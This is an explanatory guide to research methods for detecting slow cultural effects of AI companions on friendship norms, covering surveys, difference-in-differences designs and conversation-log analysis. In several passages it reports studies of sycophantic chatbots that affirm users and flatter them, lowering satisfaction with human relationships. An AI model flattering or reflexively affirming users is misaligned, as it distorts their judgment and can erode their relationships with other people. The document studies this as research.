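# How to Detect Slow Cultural Effects of AI Companions

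## What a slow cultural effect is and why it is hard to detect

AI companions are AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, build products for this purpose, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini also becomes a companion when somebody treats it as one. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) likewise counts any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. A researcher who counted only subscribers to companion apps would miss people who form relationships with general chatbots. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 such people, and none of them had started out looking for a companion.

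Much research on AI companions is about how they affect their users. They may also change how people treat one another in general, including people who have never used one. Such a change in a population's norms, relationships or expectations is a cultural effect. Social scientists asked whether television, and later the internet, had such effects, and the methods they developed are the starting point for studying AI.

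The example used throughout is a chatbot that answers at three in the morning, is never in a bad mood and tends to agree. People who talk to one every evening might come to expect friends to be as available and agreeable. If enough of them did, a friend who took a day to reply might start to look like a bad friend to everybody. Lee and colleagues think such a shift is possible and compare it to the way email changed how quickly people expect coworkers to answer.

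### Norms, expectations and moods

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow because they think others follow it and approve of it. Psychologists measure these two parts separately. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most people do the descriptive norm and what most people approve of the injunctive norm. In one of its experiments, drivers returned to a hospital car park to find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the researchers had scattered litter there beforehand, 41% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the researchers had cleaned the floor. The drivers presumably disapproved of littering about equally in both cases, but they saw different evidence of what other people did.

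People can also be wrong about what others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. So asking people for their own opinion does not reveal the norm. In the running example, a researcher has to ask people both what they expect of their friends and what they think most people expect.

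Discussions of AI companions often fail to distinguish changes in a user's mood, in a user's expectations, and in what a population considers normal. An evening with a chatbot may improve someone's mood by making them less lonely. Months of such evenings may change their expectations, making them impatient with friends who reply slowly. The norm changes only when people generally, whether or not they use chatbots, think slow replies are unusual or rude.

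The three can change independently. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal problems for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one or one that challenged them, or to have no AI conversations. People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations than those who talked to the other two, but their general emotional well-being was no different. They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, while spending about as much time with other people. In a separate experiment by the same team, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot led people to expect that making a friend, relative or partner understand them would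 take more effort. These results look like the beginning of the running example, although satisfaction was an exploratory measure and three weeks is a short time. They are not yet evidence about norms, because the main outcomes did not include what participants thought other people expect.

Researchers usually report such a gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The gap here was 0.19 points and the standard deviation about 0.95, so d was 0.20. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average user of the affirming chatbot was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Most people would not notice a change of that size in themselves.

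Changes in expectations need not be harmful. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who came to demand as much emotional support from future partners as their AI companion gave them, and some who used the companion as a standard for judging real people. It also cites users of AI companions who became more open with other people and more comfortable around them. A method for detecting cultural effects has to be able to detect both harmful and beneficial changes.

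### Why the change is hard to see

Every claim about an effect compares what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the exposure. Exposure is how much a person or place uses AI companions, and what the companions say to them. Suppose a woman rates the importance of a quick reply from friends at 6 out of 7, and would have rated it 5 if she had never used a companion. The effect on her is 1 point, but researchers can observe only the 6. They have to estimate the 5 from other people's ratings or from her own earlier ones.

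They also have to say which counterfactual they mean. Knox and colleagues define harm relative to two: a world without the AI companion, and a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly. The 0.19-point gap in satisfaction is the second kind of comparison, because it compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. The first kind is often missing. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the strongest studies of whether companions replace human company are a four-week randomised trial and a 12-month panel, and neither included a group without AI.

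Four things make the counterfactual hard to estimate for slow cultural change.

The change in any one year is probably small. Suppose expectations of friends drift by d = 0.02 a year, so that they take a decade to move as far as satisfaction moved in the three-week trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.20, a simple two-group study needs about 390 people in each group. For a gap of 0.02 it needs about 39,000, because dividing the effect by ten multiplies the sample by a hundred. Other trends also make the cause harder to identify. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, point out that messaging apps already favour short and direct communication, so a change in manners since 2022 cannot automatically be attributed to chatbots. A small effect can still matter when, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, it affects hundreds of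 millions of users.

People also decide for themselves whether to use a companion, and those who do differ from those who don't. This can cause confounding, where exposure and outcome are linked because something else influences both. Loneliness is an obvious possible cause. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely. Among the lonely, 40% use a companion and 50% think a good friend should be reachable at any hour; among the rest, 10% use a companion and 20% think so. If companions have no effect, 39% of users and 27% of non-users will hold this belief, a gap of 12 points that comes entirely from loneliness. The correlation, r, which ranges from -1 to 1 with 0 meaning no linear relationship, is about 0.11. A published r of 0.11 between companion use and this belief might therefore reflect an effect of companions, loneliness, or both. Real surveys have the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues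 mention recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and say that the direction of the link is unclear.

Adjusting for loneliness would fix the invented example, but it would fix the real case only if researchers had measured loneliness accurately before people started using companions and had accounted for every other relevant factor.

Companions can also affect people who never use them. An effect of one person's exposure on someone else is called a spillover. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 participants all worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some believed their partner was a human called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI wrote more demanding messages and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). The person judged may never have used a chatbot. It is unknown whether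 such habits last outside the laboratory. If they do, comparing users with non-users will understate the effect. For example, if companions raised demanding expectations by 6 points among users and, through them, by 4 points among their friends, the difference between the two groups would be only 2 points.

Finally, the unexposed group shrinks. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. As the remaining share falls, the teenagers left in it are likely to be less and less typical, such as those with strict parents, no phone or a strong dislike of AI. If everybody in a country had used companions for years, there would be no comparison group left.

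### Entrenchment and Collingridge's dilemma

It is risky to wait until the effect is large enough for anyone to see, because by then the changed norm may be entrenched, meaning it would persist even if the technology that caused it were changed or withdrawn.

Norms can outlive their causes because people want to conform when they expect everyone else to, which is how Young (2015) defines norms in *The Evolution of Social Norms*. He gives the example of retirement in the United States, where the social security system originally encouraged people to stop work at 65. In the early 1960s Congress changed the law so that retiring at any age from 62 to 65 brought essentially the same expected benefits, yet retirements continued to cluster at 65 until well into the 1990s because 65 had become the "normal" age. Similarly, if chatbots taught friends to expect instant replies from each other, slowing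 the chatbots down would not necessarily change that expectation, since by then each friend would be replying quickly because the others do.

Young also finds that norms tend to stay stable for long periods and then shift suddenly once enough people have changed. Foot binding, for example, lasted for centuries in China and then almost vanished within a generation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes the same pattern in terms of a tipping point, a level of adoption beyond which a norm gathers momentum by itself. A slow cultural effect may therefore speed up, so a researcher who sees gradual change cannot assume it will continue at the same rate.

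In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge called this policy problem the "dilemma of control". A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, so much depended on the car that it was very hard to change. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that generative AI is vulnerable to the same problem, having spread faster than the personal computer or the commercial internet did.

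The fit is imperfect, because a company can change a chatbot with a software update far more easily than anyone can rebuild a road network. The users may be hard to change, though. Several of the thirteen committed users whom Lee and colleagues interviewed responded to unwelcome changes in ChatGPT by copying their companion's memories and instructions to a rival service. So few committed users are weak evidence about the general public, but their behaviour suggests that changing one product may not undo a habit.

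Collingridge responded to the dilemma by recommending decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge rules out. In Croy's example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, so nobody could have judged whether a correctable car was worth the extra cost. Croy's own answer is that we learn about a technology's effects gradually, and that for most technologies there is a long period when we know something and can still act on it. This seems right, and it is the reason to measure early. A rough estimate made while companions are still spreading could be more useful than a precise one made after everybody has adapted to them.

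### A first estimate from two groups

The simplest design that deals with some of these difficulties is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that gained access and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not. Suppose companions become available in one region but not in another, and surveys in both regions ask, before and after, whether people agree that a good friend should be reachable at any hour. The estimated effect is the change in agreement in the first region minus the change in the second.

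| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region where companions arrived | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Region without them | 40% | 43% | +3 points |

Agreement rose 6 points in the first region, but it also rose 3 points in the region without companions, perhaps because of messaging apps. Difference-in-differences subtracts that rise, so the estimate is (46 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 3 points. The regions don't have to start at the same level. If the second had gone from 35% to 38%, comparing only the final figures would give 8 points, while difference-in-differences would still give 3.

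The estimate assumes that agreement would have changed by the same amount in both regions if companions had never arrived. Nobody can check this directly, but it is easier to believe if surveys from earlier years show that the two regions moved together for a decade. If the first region was young and urban, and agreement there would have risen by 5 points anyway, the true effect is 1 point and the estimate is too high. Spillover makes the estimate too low. If companions in the first region influence people in the second, for instance through online friendships, part of the 3 points subtracted belongs to the effect.

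The small size of the effect is still a problem. With 1,000 people in each region in each survey, the margin of error around the 3 points is about 6 points either way, so the result could easily be chance. With around 10,000 instead, the margin would be about 2 points. Researchers can also gain precision when a technology reaches many places at different times, as television did, because they can make many such comparisons instead of one.

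A study like this has to follow a set order. Researchers first choose the outcomes, because a survey question that nobody asked before companions spread can't provide a baseline later. They then measure exposure, and after that choose a design that gives a believable counterfactual for the people exposed. Before trusting the estimate, they check whether non-users have changed too. Only then can they decide whether the change is real and large enough to act on.

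## Choosing what to measure and recording a baseline

A measurable claim states a population, a norm or expectation, a direction, the smallest change that would matter, and a date. The worry that chatbots make people expect too much of their friends is too vague to test because it leaves out which people, how much more they expect, and when the change should be visible. A testable version would be that by the end of 2031, US adults will agree more strongly than in 2026, by at least d = 0.10, that a close friendship takes a lot of effort.

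Researchers should decide the smallest effect that matters before they see any results, because in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is statistically detectable. If the standard deviation is 1 point on a 7-point scale, a d of 0.10 changes the average as much as one adult in ten moving up a full point while nobody else changes. Researchers who think that is too small to matter can choose 0.20 instead, which requires a much smaller study.

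The table sets out this claim and three others, all for the end of 2031. The sizes are only examples.

| Topic | Population | Norm or expectation | Smallest change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | US adults, whether or not they use companions | How much effort a close friendship takes | Up by d = 0.10 |
| AI friends and partners | Adults in one country | Whether most people there accept romance with an AI | 10 points more say yes |
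| First source of support | US adults, whether or not they use companions | Whom they would turn to first when upset | 5 points more choose an AI |
| Possible benefit | US adults who often feel lonely | Whether they get the emotional support they need | 5 points more do, and they see close friends and family as often as before |

The last row is included because a researcher who looks only for harm will miss a benefit. Americans disagree about which to expect. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% thought they do more to help, and 27% weren't sure. Asking users whether they feel helped won't settle the question either, so it is better to measure whether lonely people's lives change.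 RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 92% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it at least somewhat helpful, but the researchers noted that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

The direction of an effect can also be hard to guess. The affirming chatbot tested by Ibrahim and colleagues raised the effort people expected, but someone who practises difficult conversations with a companion might come to find them easier.

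### How to measure a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *Norms in the Wild* (2017), calls beliefs about what others do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others think one should do normative expectations. They correspond to the descriptive and injunctive norms of Cialdini and colleagues. For the friend who is slow to reply, a questionnaire in her style might have five questions:

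1. When a friend messages you in the evening, do you usually reply the same evening?
2. Should a good friend reply the same evening?
3. Out of 100 people your age, how many usually do?
4. Out of 100 people your age, how many think a good friend should?
5. Would you still do it if you found out that most people don't, and that nobody minds?

Questions 3 and 4 measure the two kinds of expectation, and question 5 tests whether they affect behavior. Someone who would reply the same evening regardless of those expectations is following a habit or a personal conviction. For Bicchieri, a social norm exists only if enough people would behave differently if their expectations changed.

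Researchers can also compare people's guesses in question 4 with the real answers to question 2. A gap may be an early warning of change. If most people privately accepted AI partners but thought that others disapproved, open acceptance could spread quickly once they learned they were wrong.

Respondents may not bother to guess carefully what others think, so the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, paid people for accurate guesses. Participants read about a situation and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earned money if their rating matched the most common one among the other participants. Somebody who privately finds AI girlfriends ridiculous, but believes that most people accept them, does best by rating them as appropriate. Krupka and Weber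 tested the method on a game in which one player divides money with another, and the ratings helped predict how players' behaviour changed between versions of the game.

The task's weakness is that people guess the views of whoever they are matched with. If the other participants come from an online panel with unusually many chatbot users, the task measures the norm among panel members. Researchers should tell participants whom they are matched with and keep that group the same every year.

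Both methods work better with a concrete case than with a general question about friendship. A vignette is a short description of an invented situation in which researchers vary a detail at random. For example, Sam tells his friend Priya about a bad day, and she replies within the hour, the next morning or two days later. Each respondent reads one version and rates Priya as a friend. If a next-morning reply lowered her average rating by 0.4 points in 2026 and 0.7 points in 2031, compared with a reply within the hour, then people have come to expect faster replies, even if no respondent would say so when asked directly.

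### Duties towards humans and duties towards AI

*The Need for an Empirical Research Program Regarding Human–AI Relational Norms* (2025), by Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues, proposes a way to record what people expect of different relationships. It builds on earlier work by Earp that sorts expectations into four kinds. Care means helping with someone's needs without asking for a return. Transaction means keeping track of favours so that the exchange is fair. Hierarchy means that one person has authority over the other, and mating covers sex and romance. Americans in the earlier research expected a lot of care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. Their ratings also predicted how a new group of participants would judge particular acts, which is good evidence that the ratings measure something real. The new group thought it worse, for instance, to neglect someone's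 emotional needs in a friendship than in a relationship where people expect less care.

Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, then surveyed 432 US adults about seven relationships: coworkers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, therapist and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Participants imagined a world ten years ahead. Depending on the condition, they read about two humans or about a human and a superintelligent AI, and rated how far each party should or should not follow each of the four norms.

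People resisted care and mating norms for relationships with an AI, including those between friends or partners. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher. Other expectations barely differed between human relationships and relationships with an AI. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two sets of answers, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, which people rejected for humans and AI alike, and 0.15 for fair exchange between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a sample of this size could miss a modest one.

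The survey is a weak baseline for attitudes to today's companions because it is about an imagined AI in an imagined future. Its questions about two humans are more useful, because researchers could repeat them every year. Reinecke and Earp ask whether people used to AI will come to expect "one-way" relationships with other humans, in which only one partner has any needs. Participants rated each party separately, so repeating the questions could detect this change. If it happened, people's ratings of how much care a friend owes them would hold steady or rise, while their ratings of how much care they owe the friend would fall.

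Such a change is possible in principle. Reinecke and Earp point out that over the past century patients went from expecting doctors to make decisions for them to expecting a share in those decisions. But the ratings record respondents' own opinions, so to measure a norm researchers would also have to ask respondents how they think most people would answer.

Norms of friendship and romance also differ between groups. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) cites evidence that people with insecure attachments, who tend to worry about closeness or avoid it, are more likely to keep score with friends and partners. If such people are also drawn to AI companions, insecure attachment could be a confounder, as could loneliness.

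### Existing surveys as a baseline

Three organisations already survey large samples about AI and relationships, and any of them could save a researcher a year or two. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs the Global Dialogues. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, runs the Rapid Surveys. Pew surveys its American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults.

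| | Sample | Frequency | Closest question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round, from around 70 countries | Every two months in 2025 | Whether AI companions and romantic partners are acceptable | Everyone |
| Rapid Surveys | New sample of several thousand US adults each round | At least twice a year, but with different questions | Whether they prefer a human or an AI for emotional support | Only people who have used a chatbot |
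| American Trends Panel | 3,488 US adults in June 2026 | Two surveys with AI questions in the first half of 2026 | Whether chatbots help or hurt "your relationships with other people" | Only people who use chatbots |

The Global Dialogues are the best starting point for measuring the acceptability of AI friends and partners. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Because the first two figures are so far apart, researchers can't treat "acceptance of AI companions" as one attitude.

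With 1,000 people in each round, the 17% would have to rise by about 3.5 points between rounds to be distinguishable from sampling error. The sample is also too small to track any one country, since 1,000 people spread over 70 countries is about 14 each. That is a serious limitation because norms vary a lot from place to place. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that agreement on one question about AI's impact on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Some of this spread is probably chance, but a change in the mix of countries could still move the global figure even if nobody had changed their mind. A researcher interested in Britain could start instead from the *UK national survey on attitudes to AI companions aggregate data* (2025), which includes a question on whether companions are a good or bad addition to society.

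The closest wording on where people turn for support is in the National Center for Health Statistics' *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire* (2025), which asks people who have used a chatbot to choose between an AI, a human, "it depends" and no preference. Because only chatbot users answer, the share who prefer an AI can change simply because more people start using chatbots. Suppose 20 of 100 early users prefer an AI. Then another 100 people, who are more cautious, start using chatbots, and only 5 of them prefer an AI. The share falls from 20% to 12.5%, which looks like a return to human company even though the original users' preferences haven't changed. Asking all adults would avoid this.

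In its *Nonsubstantive Change Request* (2026), the National Center for Health Statistics said that the eighth round of its Rapid Surveys System would help "establish a baseline that can be tracked over time". A baseline needs a second measurement, but the new topics in the Center's April 2026 request for the ninth round were folic acid, diet and processed food. The Center also accepts some bias in return for speed. According to its *RSS7 Quality Profile Tables*, the cumulative response rates in the seventh round's two panels were 13.3% and 3.8%. Weighting can correct for age or education, but people who ignore survey invitations may still feel differently about chatbots from people who accept them.

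Pew's questions are useful mostly as a supplement to these. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the Pew Research Center asked people who don't use chatbots whether fear of being judged by others was one of the reasons. This question comes closer to measuring a normative expectation than anything in the other two surveys, but Pew didn't ask it of users, who might fear judgement just as much.

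Neither US questionnaire has a question on how much effort people expect human relationships to take, and CIP's summaries report no result for one. A researcher would have to write the question and pay to add it to an existing survey, along with one on how much effort people think others expect to make.

### Why behaviour changes later

People don't always act on their attitudes. In the survey Kikuchi and colleagues reported, 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness more than they help, the highest share of any age group, yet younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. So a study also needs behavioural outcomes, such as how many hours people spend with friends and how many single people move in with a partner. These have much longer baselines than any question about AI. Since 2003, for example, the American Time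 Use Survey has collected diaries of how Americans spend their day. The Rapid Surveys also include marital status and how often people get together in a typical week with those they feel close to.

Behaviour probably changes more slowly than expectations. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap in satisfaction but not in time spent with others. Friends have standing arrangements, and couples have leases and children, which can delay changes in behaviour. The number of people with partners changes especially slowly because it reflects partnerships formed over many years. Suppose 10% of single people move in with a partner each year, and AI companions reduce this to 9%. Out of 1,000 single people, 900 would still be single after one year without companions and 910 with them, a gap of 1 percentage point. After five years, the numbers would be about 590 and 624, a gap of 3.4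 points.

Counting new partnerships each year would show the change sooner than counting everyone who has a partner, but it requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a yearly rate of 9% from one of 10%, a study needs about 13,500 single people in each group. Attitudes are therefore the better early signal, while behaviour is more useful for checking whether a shift in attitudes had any consequences.

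### How measurement fails

A trend is only reliable if the question stays the same in every round. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* describes the 11% as people who would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes a similar share as willing "should AI become advanced enough", which is much easier to agree to. If one wording replaced the other between two rounds, the difference in answers could look like a cultural change.

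The answer options matter as much as the question. When Pew asked about chatbots for loneliness, 27% of respondents chose "not sure." If a later survey dropped that option and the unsure people divided like everybody else, the share answering "hurt" would rise from 39% to 54%. When a wording has to change, researchers can ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one. They can then subtract the difference between the halves, which is the effect of the wording, from the trend.

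The words in a survey question can also change their meaning while the question stays the same. "AI companion" has no settled meaning even now. YouGov, a polling company, asked nearly 10,000 people about "AI intimacy companions", a category that ranged from chatbots to sex dolls, according to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance*. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed people who use AI for "emotional or social purposes", which could include asking for advice about a party. Describing the thing, for example as "a computer program that people chat with as they would with a friend", is safer than relying on a label.

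The word "friend" may be the harder case. If some people start counting a chatbot as a close friend, the average number of close friends will rise even if they see no more of anybody. Researchers should therefore specify from the first round whether to count AI. They can find such ambiguities early by asking a few people to explain how they understood each question. Gallup, another polling company, did this with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before settling on AI questions whose answers it plans to compare over time.

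Respondents may also change the standard they judge by, which psychologists call response shift. Suppose people rate their friends at 5.5 out of 7 in 2026 and 5.2 in 2031. Either the friends have become worse or the respondents have become more demanding. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed using anchoring vignettes to tell these apart, by having everybody also rate the same invented person. If the rating of an invented friend who listens well but sometimes cancels falls from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same years, the standard must have risen, because the invented friend is the same. Researchers usually try to remove response shift from survey results, but in the running example a rising standard is the effect to be measured, and the invented friend is one of the cheapest ways to measure it.

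No technique fully makes up for a late baseline. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who ask chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a single year. If their expectations of friends had already changed by then, a survey starting in 2027 would record the changed expectations as normal and measure only later changes. Older surveys with similar questions can fill part of the gap, as can comparisons with places or age groups where companions are still rare. Asking people in 2027 what they expected of their friends in 2022 is a poor substitute, because they are likely to base their answers on what they expect now.

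## Measuring who uses AI companions, how much, and what the companions say

Surveys of norms can show that expectations of friends have changed, but to tell whether AI companions contributed, researchers also need to know who uses companions, how much, and what the companions say. Published figures from 2026 for the share of people who use companions range from 4% to 33%, mostly because pollsters asked different people different questions.

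### Why the surveys disagree

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot, and 49% said they do. Of those users, 8% use one for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, which is 4% and 10% of all adults. Three months later, Rainie and Husser of Elon University classed 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". In November, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of young people in which 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

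| | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,119 US adults | Ever using a chatbot for companionship | 4% |
| Pew | The same adults | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon | 4,031 US adults who use the internet | Any of seven uses in the past six months | 27% |
| Gallup | 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

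Elon's figure is high because one of the seven uses it counted was to "amuse or entertain themselves". Of the people it counted, 66% had used AI for entertainment and only 20% for companionship when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The 38% who had asked for personal advice are about 10% of internet users, which matches Pew's figure for emotional support or advice. Pew also found that 25% of adults use chatbots for fun, so its total would have been at least 25% if it had counted them as companion users. The two surveys largely agree on how Americans use chatbots but define companionship differently.

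The samples differ too, but that seems to matter less. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and interviews some members by phone. Elon used an online panel run by YouGov, whose members sign up to take surveys and may be keener on chatbots than other people. If that had badly distorted the results, the two surveys would not have got such similar answers to the narrow questions.

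Small changes in wording can change survey results even among the same people. Of the 1,000 companion users in Elon's survey, 20% chose loneliness from a list of reasons for using AI, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it "just to feel less alone". When Rainie and Husser offered three descriptions of the relationship, 17% said the AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante and 45% said it was just a tool. When they asked directly whether people considered AI a friend, 31% said yes.

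Gallup's 33% can't be compared directly with either American figure. The survey ran from late May to August 2026 and included only people aged 22 or younger (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*), and use varied a lot between countries. According to Gault, only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil, so the American share using it as a companion may well be below 33%. Gault also describes the 33% both as people who "had an AI companion" and as people who used AI as one. Somebody who once asked ChatGPT to keep them company on a bad night might say they had used AI as a companion but not that they had one.

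Surveys that count anyone who has ever tried a companion produce the highest figures, which is why Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* has a much higher figure than other surveys. In the same survey, only about half of American teenagers used companions at least a few times a month.

Defining companion use too broadly makes its effects harder to detect. Suppose that talking to AI when lonely lowers people's satisfaction with their friends by d = 0.20, and that asking it for jokes has no effect. If only 20% of "companion users" talk to it when lonely and the rest only ask for jokes, the average difference between users and non-users is d = 0.04, and detecting it takes 25 times as many people. Researchers can avoid this by asking everyone how often they use AI for each purpose. They can then apply any definition, including the ones other pollsters used.

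### Self-reports, transcripts and logs

Researchers can measure exposure by asking people about it, by asking them to donate their conversations, or by using the company's own records.

| | Cost | What it covers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Low: a few questions in an existing survey | Every product, and people who use none | People misjudge how much they use AI and forget what it said |
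| Donated transcripts | High: software, payment and secure storage for each donor | The actual words, for people who agree | Donors differ from people who refuse |
| Platform logs | Low for the company, but outsiders usually can't get them | Every conversation on one product | Nothing about other products, non-users or life offline |

Self-reports of technology use are often inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of only 0.38 between how much people said they used phones, social media and similar technology and how much their devices recorded. Nobody knows whether people estimate their chatbot use any more accurately. Random errors shrink the measured correlation between use and any outcome. A true correlation of 0.10 between hours of use and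 expectations of friends would appear as about 0.04, and a study would need roughly 5,400 people to detect it instead of 780. Systematic errors are worse because they can also create a false correlation. If lonely people overestimate their use, for example, heavy use will look more closely tied to loneliness than it is.

Usage logs don't depend on people's memory, but they cover only one product. According to Rainie and Husser, 47% of American companion users regularly use at least two chatbots or chatbot personalities. If someone switched from Replika to Claude, Replika's logs would look the same as if that person had given up AI companions. Logs also don't measure friendships, so researchers have to link them to a survey, which requires the users' permission.

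### What donated chats showed on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, is the most detailed study that combines surveys and transcripts. The researchers surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. They also asked participants to donate their chat histories, and 237 did. Donors installed a browser extension that exported their conversations and let them remove sensitive passages before uploading them. The donated histories contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 chat sessions, or about 100 messages a session.

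A language model running on the researchers' own server summarised the purpose of each session, and GPT-4o sorted the summaries into themes. To check the themes, the researchers showed people five summaries from one theme and one from another and asked them to find the odd one out. For the chat sessions, people chose correctly 93% of the time.

Measures of companion use differed greatly depending on the source of the data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. Slightly over 50% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. More than 80% of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support.

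Part of the gap can be explained without assuming that people hide or don't know why they use companions. The survey allowed only one main reason, so a person who came for entertainment and stayed for the company would not be among the 12%. The 80% is a share of sessions rather than people, and it comes only from donors. Some of those sessions may also be fiction. One summary that the researchers give as an example of emotional support describes a user asking a wise being for help to "carry on their legacy" during a conflict, which sounds like a scene from a story. The odd-one-out test can't rule this out, because it shows that the themes are distinct, not that the model put every session in the right one.

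The gap between 12% and 50% is more convincing because both figures describe the same participants. A single question about people's main reason for using a chatbot would therefore miss many people who think of it as a friend.

Single people, people who confided more in chatbots and people with lower well-being were also more likely to donate. It is unclear whether heavier users donated more or less often, because Zhang and colleagues wrote that they donated more often, but the negative coefficient in their table means the opposite. The researchers corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results accordingly. They estimated that chance from age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but left out how much people confided and how heavily they used the chatbots, although both strongly predicted donating.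 The correction therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the factors it leaves out.

People who mainly sought companionship scored lower on well-being than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them more. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship. The researchers had no non-users to compare with. They also surveyed everybody only once, so they can't tell whether companions make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out companions. A later study that questioned Character.AI users twice is more informative.

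Their measure of intensity also mixes use with attachment. It averages seven questions, including how long people chat each day and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. The answers are closely correlated, so combining them made little difference here. But attachment could result from long use, so anyone reusing the measure to study effects should separate the two.

### Classifying conversations without reading them

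Companies have far more conversations than any researcher could collect through donations, but they can't let staff read millions of private chats, so they use AI to read them and show people only the totals. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its system in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude first summarises each conversation, for example by noting its topic. A program then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, following instructions to leave out private details. The system discards groups with too few people so that nobody can be picked out. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

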